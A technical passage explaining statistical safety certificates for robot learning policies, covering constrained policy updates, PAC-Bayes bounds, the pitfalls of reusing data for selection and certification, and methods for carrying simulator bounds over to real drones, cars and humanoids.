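Let v be the violation probability minus the permitted level β, so that v is negative when the policy is safe enough. Let g be the gradient of v, which shows how v changes with each policy parameter. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes a step s₀ that improves performance. RSGF-RL takes the step s that is closest to s₀ and satisfies

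a · v + g · s + (c/2) · ‖s‖² ≤ 0

and then changes the parameters by h · s. The engineer chooses the positive numbers a, c and h. The term g · s is the predicted rise in v, and the squared term adds a reserve because the prediction gets worse for longer steps.

For example, suppose β is 5% and the violation probability is 3%, so v is −0.02. The policy has one parameter, with g = 0.1, a = 1, c = 0.1 and h = 0.5. The learning algorithm proposes a step of 0.5, which would raise the violation probability to about 5.5%. The condition allows a step of at most 0.18, which raises it to about 3.9%. Each update can use at most a fraction a · h of the remaining margin, here one half, so the violation probability can reach at most 4%, 4.5% and 4.75% after the first three updates, and it never crosses 5%. This holds if v and g are exact, the first policy is safe, and g changes slowly enough for the chosen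 c and h.

In practice the program has to estimate v and g from N runs. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy is safe, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ, all of the first K updates satisfy

v ≤ ζ + ε + (√d · ζ′ + ε)² / (2a(c − L·h))

Here d is the number of parameters, ζ and ζ′ are the systematic errors in the estimates of v and of each component of g, ε is the permitted sampling error, and L limits how fast g can change. If the first policy is unsafe, its excess shrinks towards this level.

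The guarantee weakens with every update, because each has its own chance δ of misleading data. With δ at 0.1%, the confidence is 95% after 50 updates, and after 1,000 there is none left. A team can compensate by choosing a smaller δ, which is cheap because the number of runs depends only on its logarithm. The number of parameters is the expensive part. If every component of a single run's gradient estimate lies between −B and B, the proposition requires

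N ≥ 2d · B² · ln(4d/δ) / ε²

runs for each update, or slightly more in some cases with very few parameters.

The paper's drone policy has more than 131,000 weights between its hidden layers alone, and its training takes about 4,000 updates. With B = 1, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence over the whole training, the formula requires about 640 million runs per update. Even if training consisted of a single update, that update would need 420 million runs. A policy with eight parameters would need about 24,000 runs per update over the same 4,000 updates. Even with 640 million runs per update and no systematic error, the drone's settings would only guarantee that v stays below roughly 0.15, which allows a violation probability of 20% instead of the permitted 5%.

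### A humanoid and a small drone

Training used 8,192 simulated drones, each flying for 24 steps, or about a quarter of a second, between updates. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet the theory's requirements for the number of runs or the step size. They also acknowledge that they have no tight bounds on the systematic errors and that the guarantees are loose compared with the observed safety. The experiments therefore test a practical algorithm inspired by the theory.

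They also changed the constraint. Scoring each run as 0 or 1 tended to stall the learning, possibly because it gives so little feedback, so the program counts every unsafe time step instead. If the expected number of unsafe steps per run is at most β, the probability of having any is also at most β. This substitute is cautious, because one long violation counts many times. But the program also counts each step 1% less than the one before, which weakens the link to the violation probability. By the paper's own formula, this leaves no guarantee for ten-second runs (500 steps for the humanoid and 1,000 for the drone), because the limit on the violation probability is above 100% for both robots.

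Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard learning algorithm in robotics, proposes the steps. A Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl in simulation. When walking, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, limit its tilt and keep its centre of pressure within its footprint. Averaged over five repetitions, RSGF-RL had substantially fewer runs with a violation during training than plain PPO, and ended with a similar reward. In the squatting task, it was both safer and better at the task than constrained policy optimisation, an established method. PPO with an added safety penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL if the penalty's weight was right for the task, so the main practical advantage of RSGF-RL is that engineers don't have to search for this weight.

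The aerial test used a Crazyflie, a drone small enough to fly indoors. The drone's target changed every five seconds, and the drone had to stay at least 0.1 metres from the arena's edge and from obstacles, some of which moved towards it. In simulation, RSGF-RL kept the violation rate low throughout training and achieved a return comparable to PPO's. PPO violated the constraint more often, even with a safety penalty, and a larger penalty made its training unstable.

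The policies then ran on the real humanoid and drone without further training. The drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside the arena, but the paper does not report how many flights it made, so readers cannot compute a bound for the hardware.

All the learning took place in simulation, where a crash does no damage. Safety during training matters most on a physical robot, but collecting enough data there is difficult because the drone's 790 million training steps correspond to 91 days of continuous flight. For a policy trained in a simulator, certifying the final version takes far less work than guaranteeing every update. If the team fixed the drone's policy and simulated 8,192 complete flights without a violation, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the violation probability in that simulator would be 0.04%, with 95% confidence.

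## When the runs that chose the policy also certify it

Kobilarov's proof requires the policy distribution and the damping strength α to be chosen before the runs, but in practice both usually depend on the results. A policy chosen because it did well in a batch of runs was probably also lucky in that batch, so a bound computed from the same runs tends to be too low.

### A hundred equally bad policies

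Suppose a team has 100 policies, and each collides in 10% of runs. The team tests each policy on 100 separate runs, computes a 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its collision rate, and keeps the policy with the lowest bound. A policy's bound falls below the true 10% only if it has at most four collisions, which happens 2.4% of the time. The chance that at least one policy's bound is too low is 38% with 20 policies and 91% with 100. With 100 policies, the one selected typically has three collisions, so the team reports with 95% confidence that its collision rate is at most 7.6%, although it will still collide in an average of ten of its next 100 runs.

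Kobilarov's bound is loose enough to offset some of this luck, but how much depends on the number of parameters. Suppose 30% of runs end in a collision whatever the gains are. After 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence bound for the unchanged distribution is 37.7%. A search then moves the distribution's mean away from the gains of the runs that collided, in the direction that lowers the estimate most.

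With eight gains, the lowest bound this search finds is about 36%, which still holds. With 1,000 gains, the runs that collided will have something in common by chance. Moving the gains by a total of 0.9 standard deviations, or 0.03 each, cuts the estimated collision rate from 30% to about 6%. The slack at that distance is 11.6%, so the certified bound is about 17%, although the robot still collides in 30% of runs. The bound's distance penalty therefore doesn't protect against selection when there are many parameters. PROPS also searches for the lowest bound, so it is exposed to the same error, though its published policies have only eight or nine parameters.

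### Batches that depend on each other

Kobilarov's proof also assumes that the batches are independent, but they are not, because the results of the first batch determine the policy distribution that produces the second. If, before the first run, the team fixed the distribution it wants to certify, a different argument gives the same bound without assuming independence.

Imagine a score that starts at 1. After each run, multiply it by

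exp( αμ − ψ(αX) − (α²/2) · V )

where μ is the expected cost under the new distribution, X is the weighted cost of the run and V is b² · exp(D2), with D2 measured from the distribution that produced the run. Earlier runs may have influenced that distribution, but it is known by the time the run starts. Given everything that happened before, the weighted cost still has mean μ and a second moment of at most V. The inequality for ψ from the original proof then shows that the factor is at most 1 on average.

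The score therefore cannot grow on average, which makes it a *supermartingale*. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it ends at 1/δ or higher is at most δ. If it ends lower, taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound in Proposition 1. Nobody can compute the score, since μ is unknown, but the rearranged bound contains only known quantities.

This argument would apply if an engineer proposed a policy distribution in advance and certified it with runs from a robot that was learning something else. Usually, though, the robot has just learned the distribution from the same runs that are used to certify it, and the argument does not cover that case.

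### The largest cost seen is not a limit

The maximum cost bᵢ in the bound must be at least the largest cost possible in batch i, which can be far higher than the largest cost observed. Suppose a run costs 0.05 unless the robot crashes, which happens once in 500 runs and costs 100. The expected cost is then 0.25. A test of 200 runs has a 67% chance of containing no crash, in which case the largest observed cost is 0.05. Using that value as b, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.054 at 95% confidence, about a fifth of the true expected cost. With the correct b of 100, the bound is 8.7, which is valid but too loose to be very useful.

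A team can avoid this by choosing a cost cap beforehand and scoring every run that exceeds it at the cap. The certificate then bounds the capped cost.

### Stopping when the bound looks good

Kobilarov's algorithm computes the bound after every iteration and stops training once the bound is low enough. Each check is another chance to stop on a lucky batch of runs. Suppose a robot isn't learning and collides in 10% of runs. The team makes 100 new runs after each iteration and stops as soon as the Clopper–Pearson bound on the collision rate is below 10%. Each check has a 2.4% chance of producing a false certificate. Over 28 checks, the number of iterations in Kobilarov's plots, the chance of at least one false certificate is 49%.

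His own bounds share most of their runs from one iteration to the next and are much looser, so the true error rate is probably far lower. But the theory only limits the error rate to 28 times 5%, which is more than 100%.

### Fresh runs and held-out runs

The simplest solution is to freeze the policy at the end of training, test it on fresh runs, and apply the exact binomial bound to the results. However, the robot then has to run the new policy before the policy is certified.

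Thomas and colleagues split the old runs so that the ones used to choose a policy don't also certify it. Their algorithm uses one fifth of the runs to search for a single candidate policy, and reweights the other four fifths to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". They explain the split with an example of two policies. If each is wrongly declared safe with probability δ and the team accepts whichever passes, the error rate can be as high as 2δ, and a real search considers far more than two policies.

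The same split would fix Kobilarov's bound. If the held-out runs never influence the learning, then the learning runs alone determine every policy distribution, including the final one, and we can calculate α from the distances between these distributions. Given the learning runs, the held-out runs are independent of each other. Proposition 1 then applies as proved, and we can still certify the new policy before its first run. For a shift of one standard deviation, holding out 800 of 1,000 runs raises the slack from 12.8% to 14.3%. The larger drawback is that the robot has only 200 runs to learn from.

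Reusing test runs weakens the separation between choosing a policy and certifying it. Thomas and colleagues describe an incremental algorithm, Daedalus, which discards its test runs after each accepted policy. A variant, Daedalus2, keeps them, so later candidates are tested partly on runs that helped to shape them. Thomas and colleagues still recommend Daedalus2, because its test set keeps growing and they expect the error from reuse to be small compared with the looseness of their strictest bound. Their experiments allowed up to 5% of policies to be wrongly declared safe. The actual share was zero on a small grid world and an advertising problem, and below 0.6% on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must climb out of a valley. Reuse did little harm on these three small problems, but there is still no proof that Daedalus2 stays within the limit in general.

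The held-out data also has to match the claim. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) gives guarantees for environments that the robot did not encounter in training, provided they come from the same distribution. To test this claim, a team has to hold out whole environments, not just runs.

### Paying for several attempts

A team that wants to use all its runs to both choose and certify a policy can make each bound stricter. Suppose it lists K candidates before seeing the runs and computes each one's bound with an error probability of δ/K. The chance that any of the K bounds is false is then at most δ (a *union bound*), so the team can safely pick the best. In the example of the 100 bad policies, this correction raises the luckiest policy's limit from 7.6% to 13.2%, which is above the true 10%.

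In Kobilarov's formula, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(K/δ), so the slack grows slowly with K. The table gives the slack for a 0/1 cost with 1,000 old runs, a shift of one standard deviation and 95% confidence overall.

| Repair | Slack |
|---|---|
| None needed: distribution and α fixed in advance | 12.8% |
| Learn from 200 runs, certify with the other 800 | 14.3% |
| Union bound over 10 values of α | 17.0% |
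| Union bound over 28 checks | 18.5% |
| Union bound over 100 candidates | 20.3% |
| Union bound over 100 million candidates | 34.1% |

The last row would cover a policy with eight gains if the search had to round each mean to one of ten values listed beforehand and kept the widths fixed. A grid over α is rarely worthwhile, since the team can use the earlier formula for α instead.

A less demanding fix is available when the team repeatedly checks one fixed policy distribution. The score in the supermartingale argument, like the running score in Snyder and colleagues' test, has at most a δ chance of *ever* reaching 1/δ (Ville's inequality). The bound therefore holds after every run at once, and the team can stop whenever it likes. However, α has to stay fixed, and each α gives the tightest bound for only one number of runs. If the team stops after four times as many runs as it planned for,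 or a quarter as many, the slack is 25% larger than it would have been with the right α. This fix does not help when the policy changes between checks, since each new policy needs its own score.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory covers every possible policy distribution at once, including one that a search chose with the same data. The team first fixes a policy distribution P₀, called the prior, and then collects N environments. Let C(P) be the expected cost of policy distribution P in new environments and Ĉ(P) its average cost in the N environments, with all costs between 0 and 1. The theorem that Majumdar and colleagues use states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every P satisfies

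kl( Ĉ(P) ‖ C(P) ) ≤ ( KL(P ‖ P₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ) / N

Here kl(p ‖ q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures the gap between two rates. The certificate is the largest C(P) that satisfies the inequality.

The proof uses the fact that, for any function f of the policy parameters, the average of f under P is at most KL(P ‖ P₀) plus the logarithm of the average of eᶠ under P₀. For each policy, let f be N times the kl gap between its average cost in the data and its true expected cost. The average of eᶠ under P₀ doesn't depend on P, and it has an expected value of at most 2√N because the team chose P₀ before seeing the data. By Markov's inequality, this average exceeds 2√N/δ with probability at most δ. When it doesn't, the PAC-Bayes inequality holds for every P, so searching through more distributions doesn't make the bound more likely to fail.

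The KL term loosens the bound to account for the search over policies. If the prior spreads its probability evenly over K policies and the team chooses a single one, KL is ln K, the same term as in the union bound. KL is smaller if the team chooses a mixture of policies.

The square-root bound given earlier is a simpler and looser form of this theorem. Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, add a third form. If R is the right-hand side of the theorem divided by 2, then

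C(P) ≤ ( √(Ĉ(P) + R) + √R )²

The third form is provably tighter than the simple form exactly when it gives a bound below 25%. For an average cost of 2% in 1,000 environments, with a KL of 5 and 99% confidence, the simple form gives a bound of 10.3%, the third form 6.1% and the full theorem 5.3%.

### What PAC-Bayes control has certified

Majumdar and colleagues trained a simulated ground robot to avoid obstacles using a depth sensor. With 1,000 training environments, its certified collision-free rate in new environments was 87.9%. A robot arm that learned to grasp from 2,000 objects had a certified success rate of 70.6%. The Parrot Swing, a small drone that is part quadrotor and part fixed-wing aircraft, had a certified collision-free rate of 88.6% with 1,000 simulated environments.

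The real Swing then flew through unseen obstacle courses in a netted area, with a simulated depth sensor, and succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This result fits the certificate but supports it weakly, because a drone that succeeded 75% of the time would do at least as well in 9% of 20-trial tests. The hardware trials alone give a lower bound of only 72% on the success rate, at 95% confidence.

For the neural network policies, Ĉ(P) is the average cost over infinitely many policies, so the program estimates it from a finite number of draws and bounds the estimation error separately. The confidence in the final certificate is 1 minus the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. During the search, the program can replace the collision cost with a smoother one that is easier to optimise, as long as it computes the final bound with the original cost.

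The bound is tight only if the prior already performs well, because a large move away from it makes the KL term large. Veer and Majumdar therefore split their environments, using one part to train the prior and the other to choose the final distribution. Their simulated quadrotor sees a depth image and picks one of 25 short manoeuvres. At 99% confidence they obtained these results, with the true cost estimated from 5,000 new environments:

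| Environments in the second part | Certified cost | Estimated true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.0% | 18.3% |
| 2,000 | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| 4,000 | 21.6% | 18.4% |

An ordinary test would have given tighter bounds. If the team had fixed the policy after the first part and it had an average cost of 18.4% in the other 4,000 environments, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a bound of 20.8%, or 23.2% with 1,000 environments. PAC-Bayes is worth using only if the second round of learning improves the policy by more than the difference between the two methods' bounds, but the true cost barely changed as the second part grew from 1,000 environments to 4,000.

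Each cost in the table is the share of a 12-second flight left when the drone hits something, so the costs are also not collision rates. Veer and Majumdar interpret the last certificate as a guarantee that the drone will get through 78.45% of unseen obstacle courses on average. But a drone that always crashed after 80% of the flight would never complete a course, and its cost of 20% would still be within the certified limit.

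*Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer, 2021) uses a similar cost and adds protection against wind. For each manoeuvre, it computes a *funnel*, a region that the vehicle provably stays inside under any disturbance up to a set size. Training then counts a collision if any part of the funnel touches an obstacle. For a simulated drone, the certified cost was 19.7%, and the estimated true cost was 15.7% in still air and 19.0% with wind. For a simulated car, an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound of 16.7% failed when disturbances raised the cost to 17.4%. With funnels, the bound was 16.2% and the cost under disturbances was 14.4%.

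The guarantee has a small gap because a gust changes what the camera sees, so the policy may pick a different manoeuvre from the one whose funnel the program checked. Gurgen and colleagues argue, without proving it, that the vehicle stays close enough to its planned path for this not to matter much, and their simulations support the claim.

PAC-Bayes bounds usually apply to a robot that draws a new policy for each environment. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) instead draws one policy for a Parrot Swing drone and computes bounds for that policy. It uses 10,000 environments to train the prior and another 10,000 for the final distribution.

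### Accept or unresolved

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, build the final test into the learning algorithm. Their constraint is that the total safety cost of a run, with later steps counting less, may exceed a budget with probability at most β. A learning method searches for a good policy with some safety margin, and the algorithm then tests the result on fresh runs. If v is the observed share of violations and ρ is the chosen margin, it accepts the policy only if

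v + ρ/2 ≤ β

and otherwise returns "unresolved". For m constraints, it needs 2 · ln(2m/δ)/ρ² fresh runs per constraint.

Unlike the acceptance test described earlier, this one also limits the risk of rejecting a good policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, any policy it accepts meets the constraint, and any policy with a violation probability of at most β − ρ passes. For one constraint with β = 5%, ρ = 2% and 95% confidence, this takes 18,445 runs. An exact binomial test with comparable error rates would need about 1,500. The formula requires more because, like Hoeffding's inequality, it allows for the most variable outcomes possible.

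If the result is "unresolved" and another candidate is trained, the team needs new test runs and has to divide δ between the attempts. Otherwise, it is again picking the luckiest of several policies.

Lu and Yi also give a certificate that covers many policies at once, for problems with a finite number of states and actions. The program samples what happens after each action in each state and finds all the transition probabilities consistent with the samples. For any policy, it then works backwards from the end of the run to compute the highest violation probability that these transitions allow. Because only the transition probabilities are uncertain, the same samples can certify any policy in the class, including one chosen after looking at them. In a simulated power network with one battery, the program returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials using 1,500 samples for each state and action.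 A drone with continuous states and a camera would need a different method.

### Checking a published certificate

A reader can test most published certificates with these questions:

1. What counts as a failure? If the certified number is an average score, it may not limit the collision rate at all.
2. Does the certificate cover one fixed policy, or a robot that draws a new policy for each run?
3. Did the certifying runs help to choose the policy, the prior, α or the number of past batches? If they did, the bound needs a term that pays for the choice, such as ln K or KL.
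4. How many policies, random seeds and training attempts did the team certify before publishing this one? Without a correction, the error probability may be δ multiplied by that number.
5. Did the team fix the number of runs and checks in advance? If not, it needs a bound that holds at any stopping time.
6. Were the runs independent? If earlier runs shaped later policies, the proof has to allow for that.
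7. Does the maximum cost follow from the definition of the cost, or is it the largest value in the data?
8. Does the stated confidence include every error probability, such as those for estimating an average over policies or for repeated updates?
9. Can the reader recompute the bound from the number of runs and failures? At 95% confidence, a limit well below 3/n from n runs needs evidence from outside those runs.
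10. Did the runs come from the conditions in which the robot will operate? A certificate from a simulator covers the real robot only with further evidence about how the two differ.

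## Carrying a bound from the simulator to the vehicle

A bound computed from simulated runs applies only to the simulated robot. Ten million simulated flights can estimate a drone's collision rate in the simulator to within about a hundredth of a percentage point. But if the simulator leaves out the disturbed air near walls, the real drone may collide ten times as often, and the simulated flights would not reveal this.

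For a cost of 0 or 1,

real violation probability = simulated violation probability + gap

More simulated runs tighten the bound on the simulated probability but don't reduce the gap between that probability and the real one. To get a bound that applies to the real vehicle, engineers can make the simulator accurate enough for the gap to be negligible, add an assumed maximum gap to the simulated bound, or measure the gap with real runs.

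### Learning the noise from a real car

In 2019, Sheckells and colleagues tried to build an accurate enough simulator for a one-fifth-scale off-road car. They used *domain randomization*, which trains a policy in a simulator with randomly varying physics so that it can control a robot that differs from the simulated one. Engineers usually choose the amount of variation by hand, but Sheckells and colleagues learned the variation from data. Too little variation makes the policy fragile, and too much makes it overcautious.

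They drove the car manually for about 30 minutes on artificial turf, taking care to cover the speeds and steering angles that the task would need. They then fitted the model

ẋ = f(x, u) + g(x, u) · w

Here x is the car's position, heading, speed and steering angle, and u is the commanded speed and steering angle. The function f gives the average rate of change of x, g gives the size of the random deviations from it, and w is Gaussian noise that is independent from one moment to the next. Two neural networks, each with three hidden layers of 64 units, represent f and g. For a single component of x, training minimises

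Σ [ (ẋ − f)² / (2g²) + ln g ]

A larger g shrinks the squared-error term but raises ln g. The sum is lowest when g² equals the average squared error of f, so the second network learns to estimate how unpredictable the car is in each situation. It predicted larger errors in the car's position at high speeds and sharp steering angles.

For comparison, the team used a simple textbook model of a car, once without noise and once with noise of a fixed size. They tuned this size by testing policies on the real car.

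PROPS then trained a policy with eight parameters in each simulator. The car had to follow an oval track of 22 by 14 metres at a goal speed of 6.5 m/s. At the start of each run, a virtual obstacle with a radius of 0.3 to 1 metre appeared 8 metres ahead, up to 4 metres to either side of the track's centre line. A run ended after seven seconds or when the car hit the obstacle. Training took 260 iterations of 50 runs each, for a total of 13,000 runs and up to 25 hours of simulated driving. Each update used the 1,000 runs from the latest 20 iterations, and the bounds were meant to hold with 95% confidence.

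Finally, each policy drove the real car for 200 runs. The obstacles were again virtual, so a collision did no damage, and the test did not include errors in detecting obstacles. With the learned model, the car's average cost and its collision rate were both below the bounds from the simulator. The guarantees from the simple model with hand-tuned noise did not hold.

The policy from the learned model also drove faster, averaging 4.7 m/s, compared with 4.5 m/s for the policy from the hand-tuned model and 3.7 m/s for the one trained without noise. But Sheckells and colleagues report that its collision rate was similar to that of the simple model's policy. The learned model's main safety benefit was therefore a more trustworthy prediction.

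### How much one success proves

The experiment tested the bounds from one learned model on one car. By the formula for trials with no failures, a single success shows with 95% confidence only that the method fails at most 95% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the method's bounds hold at least 95% of the time, a team would need 59 successes in a row, each with new driving data, new training and new runs on the car.

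The failed guarantees are more informative because one clear counterexample is enough to show that a bound can fail on the vehicle, even after engineers tuned the simulator on that vehicle. These failures also show that the test was hard enough for a poor simulator to fail.

The collision rate measured on the car is also an estimate. With 200 independent runs, for example, the team could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 7% only if at most seven runs ended in a collision. In that case, the real runs alone would be enough to certify the policy. The runs were also not fully independent, since each began in the state where the previous one ended.

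The learned noise might also be too mild elsewhere, because the simulator draws new noise at each of the 350 steps of a run and most of the errors cancel out. A random speed error of 0.5 m/s at each step moves the car about 0.19 metres over seven seconds if nothing corrects it. If the same error lasts for the whole run, perhaps because the tyres are worn or the turf is wet, it moves the car 3.5 metres. Steering corrects part of either error, but a model with only independent noise will underestimate the effect of lasting changes.

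Separately, the bound in the published plot may be inconsistent with Kobilarov's formula. The labels on the plot's collision axis end at 7%, but the formula gives at least 7.7% for 1,000 runs at 95% confidence. A bound of 7.7% might just fit above the last label. The formula gives a value that low only if no simulated run ended in a collision and the policy had stopped changing.

The 2019 paper only outlines the bound, as a robust cost estimate plus a distance term and a term for the number of runs, and refers to the 2017 PROPS paper for the rest. Sefati and colleagues, who trained with the same model of the car, write out the cost estimate. It is Kobilarov's damped average, so the cost estimate cannot explain the difference. With Kobilarov's penalty terms, a bound of 7% would require at least 1,223 runs. A tighter limit on the second moment or a separate test of the final policy would allow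 far fewer runs. The 2019 paper does not give enough detail to tell which explanation is right, so a reader cannot recompute its bound. The comparison with the car is still useful, because the real collision rate was below the plotted number, regardless of how the team calculated it.

### Adding an allowance for mismatch

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager acknowledge that no simulator matches reality exactly, and they add an allowance α to their bounds. It limits the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between simulated and real costs:

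max over c of [ P(simulated cost ≤ c) − P(real cost ≤ c) ] ≤ α

If 90% of simulated runs have a cost of 10 or less but only 82% of real runs do, the distance is at least 8 percentage points. The distance is one-sided because only a shift towards higher costs can invalidate an upper bound.

For pass-or-fail outcomes, α limits how far the real failure rate can exceed the simulated one, and the robust bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound plus α. If 10 of 200 simulated runs fail, the ordinary bound is 8.3%, and an α of 5 percentage points raises it to 13.3%. With a million simulated runs and the same 5% failure rate, the robust bound is still about 10%, because more runs reduce only the statistical error.

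A bound computed in simulation can lose most of its stated confidence if it ignores the shift between simulator and vehicle. Suppose the robot fails in 5% of simulated runs and 8% of real ones. A 95% Clopper–Pearson bound from 200 simulated runs covers the real rate only about 55% of the time. With 2,000 simulated runs it almost never does, because the tighter bound stays closer to the simulator's 5%. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager point out this trade-off between precision and robustness, but they advise against relying on a loose bound for protection. With an explicit allowance for the shift, the reader at least knows how much mismatch the certificate can tolerate.

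For other costs, the allowance α changes the bound on the value at risk at level τ to the bound at level τ + α, so an allowance of just one percentage point invalidates a certificate for the 99th percentile. For the expected cost, the calculation moves an extra probability α from the lowest-cost runs to the maximum cost. If the maximum is 100, an allowance of 5 percentage points can therefore raise the bound by up to 5.

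In a test with the simulated Ant robot, the "real" robot was the same simulator with a different amount of randomness in its starting state. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager computed robust failure bounds with allowances of 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points, repeating each calculation 1,000 times. Whenever the actual shift was within the allowance, the bounds held at least as often as guaranteed. In a similar test of the value at risk on the Half-cheetah, one "real" robot had less randomness than the simulator. Its distance from the simulator was positive, yet the ordinary bound became more reliable. The distance can overstate the harm because it is measured only at the cost level where the simulator is most optimistic.

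The harder problem is finding α. For collisions, α depends on the real collision rate, the quantity the team wants to know. A team with enough real runs to limit α could use them to bound that rate directly. For a continuous cost, 60 real runs determine the distribution only to within about 16 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the team could not justify an allowance below about 16 points even if those runs matched the simulator perfectly. The gap also depends on the policy. A faster policy takes the vehicle into conditions where the simulator may be less accurate, so an α measured for the old policy may be too small for the new one.

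Vincent, Feldman and Schwager concede that specifying α "may be challenging". The choice will often be an engineering judgement, perhaps based on how earlier policies or similar vehicles compared with the simulator. A team that can't defend any particular value can still report how much mismatch its certificate tolerates. If the limit is 10% and the ordinary bound is 8.3%, the policy passes as long as the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most 1.7 percentage points.

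### Correcting the simulator with paired runs

A few real runs can correct a large number of simulated ones without any assumed limit on the gap. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* presents such a method, called SureSim. The team tests the robot in n real environments and recreates each of them in the simulator. It then simulates N further environments from the same distribution. With Y for a real score and f for a simulated one, the estimate of average real performance is

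estimate = (1/N) · Σ fⱼ + (1/n) · Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

where the first sum covers the extra simulated environments and the second covers the pairs. Suppose the robot succeeds in 70% of the real environments and in 78% of their simulated copies, so the simulator is 8 points too optimistic. If the success rate in the extra simulated environments is 75%, the estimate for the real robot is 67%.

The estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is badly wrong, because its average error appears in both terms with opposite signs. Its precision depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. The variance is

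Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

and cheap simulated runs can make Var(f)/N as small as the team likes. What remains is Var(Y − f)/n, compared with Var(Y)/n for real runs alone. If real and simulated scores vary equally and have correlation ρ, Var(Y − f) equals 2(1 − ρ) · Var(Y). The simulator then helps only if ρ is above 0.5, and below that, the correction adds more noise than it removes.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid this loss by multiplying the simulated scores by a factor β, a technique known as *control variates*. If the simulator predicts nothing, the best β is 0 and the estimate is the ordinary average of the real runs. With the best β and N extra simulated runs, the variance is

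(1/n) · ( 1 − ρ² · N/(N + n) ) · Var(Y)

The table shows how many pairs give the same variance as 100 real runs alone. It assumes unlimited simulated runs, equal variances and a known β.

| Correlation | Pairs needed without β | Pairs needed with the best β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 140 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 |

In practice, a finite number of simulated runs is enough. With 10,000 simulated runs and a correlation of 0.7, 103 pairs replace 200 real runs.

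In the SureSim experiments, a robot arm picked up objects, most of them toy kitchen items. For a policy trained only to pick up a tomato, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and 700 extra simulated objects, the width of the 90% confidence interval shrank from 18.7 to 16 percentage points, equivalent to needing just over 25% fewer real trials. For a more general policy with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was just over 20%. When the team restricted that policy to three easier starting positions, the correlation dropped to about −0.05, and simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

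For the tomato policy, each of the 60 real scores was an average over five attempts, and each simulated score was an average over 100. Averaging raises the correlation because it removes much of the luck in single attempts. The correlation would probably be weaker for a drone that flies each course once, in gusts that nobody can reproduce. The theorem behind SureSim also requires the extra environments to come from the same distribution as the real ones. In the experiment, they came from a different library of objects, which the team had filtered to resemble the real set. If the library objects are easier to grasp than the real ones, the estimate is too high, and nobody can detect the error from the paired scores.

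SureSim computes its interval with a method that is valid for any number of runs. Luo and colleagues estimate the correlation and variance from the pairs and treat these estimates as exact, which can make the interval too narrow when there are few pairs. The SureSim team compared the two methods using one simulator in place of the real world, and found that the control-variate interval could become less reliable as the number of simulated runs grew.

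Both methods help little when failures are rare. If a robot fails in 1% of runs, the variance of Y is about 0.01. If the simulator has the same failure rate, the variance of Y − f is the share of runs in which the simulator and the robot disagree. A simulator that predicts half of the real failures, and has as many false alarms as misses, disagrees with the robot in 1% of runs. Although it is right in 99% of runs, using it without β does not reduce the number of real runs needed, and using it with the best β reduces that number by about a quarter.

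### Using simulators to place bets

Pairing is impossible if nobody can recreate the real conditions in the simulator. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, need no pairs. Their method tests every candidate value μ for the real failure rate with a running score like the one in the sequential tests described earlier. They describe the score as a gambler's wealth, and each real run multiplies it by

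1 + λ · (y − μ)

where y is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise, and λ is a bet that the program places before the run. The method discards each candidate whose wealth reaches 20. Whatever the bets, this happens to the true rate with a probability of at most 5%, so the remaining candidates form a 95% certificate.

The simulators only determine the bets. If they predict an average of m with variance v, the bet is

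λ = κ · (m − μ) / ( v + (m − μ)² )

within limits that keep the wealth positive. The number κ, at most 1, controls how aggressive the bets are. Suppose the true failure rate is 30%, the candidate is 50%, and the simulators correctly predict 30%. With κ = 1, the bet is −0.8, so each success multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and each failure by 0.6. At this rate, the method discards the candidate after about 36 runs. If the simulators wrongly predict 70%, the bet is +0.8 and the wealth tends to shrink, so the candidate stays in the certificate. A bad simulator therefore makes the certificate wider but not invalid.

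The program can use hundreds of simulators at once and gives more weight to those that predicted the real results well. The simulators don't have to model the robot. In two tests, which replayed recorded runs of a wheeled manipulator and a four-legged robot, Chen and Weng used artificial probability distributions as simulators. In a third test, where a humanoid followed joystick commands, three versions of a physics simulator did about as well as much larger sets of artificial distributions.

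In their comparisons, the certificates were on average 52% narrower than those of nine other methods, but only 32% narrower with up to 30 real runs and 10% narrower with up to 10. Because artificial distributions did so well, much of the gain seems to come from efficient betting and comparatively little from realistic simulation. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) earlier used similar bets to improve the estimate of average performance, but without a certificate.

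When no run fails, even perfect bets cannot bring the bound below the Clopper–Pearson bound. For a candidate failure rate μ, the largest bet that keeps the wealth positive multiplies the wealth by almost 1/(1 − μ) after each run without a failure. After n such runs, the method can therefore discard μ only if (1 − μ)ⁿ is below 5%, which is the Clopper–Pearson condition.

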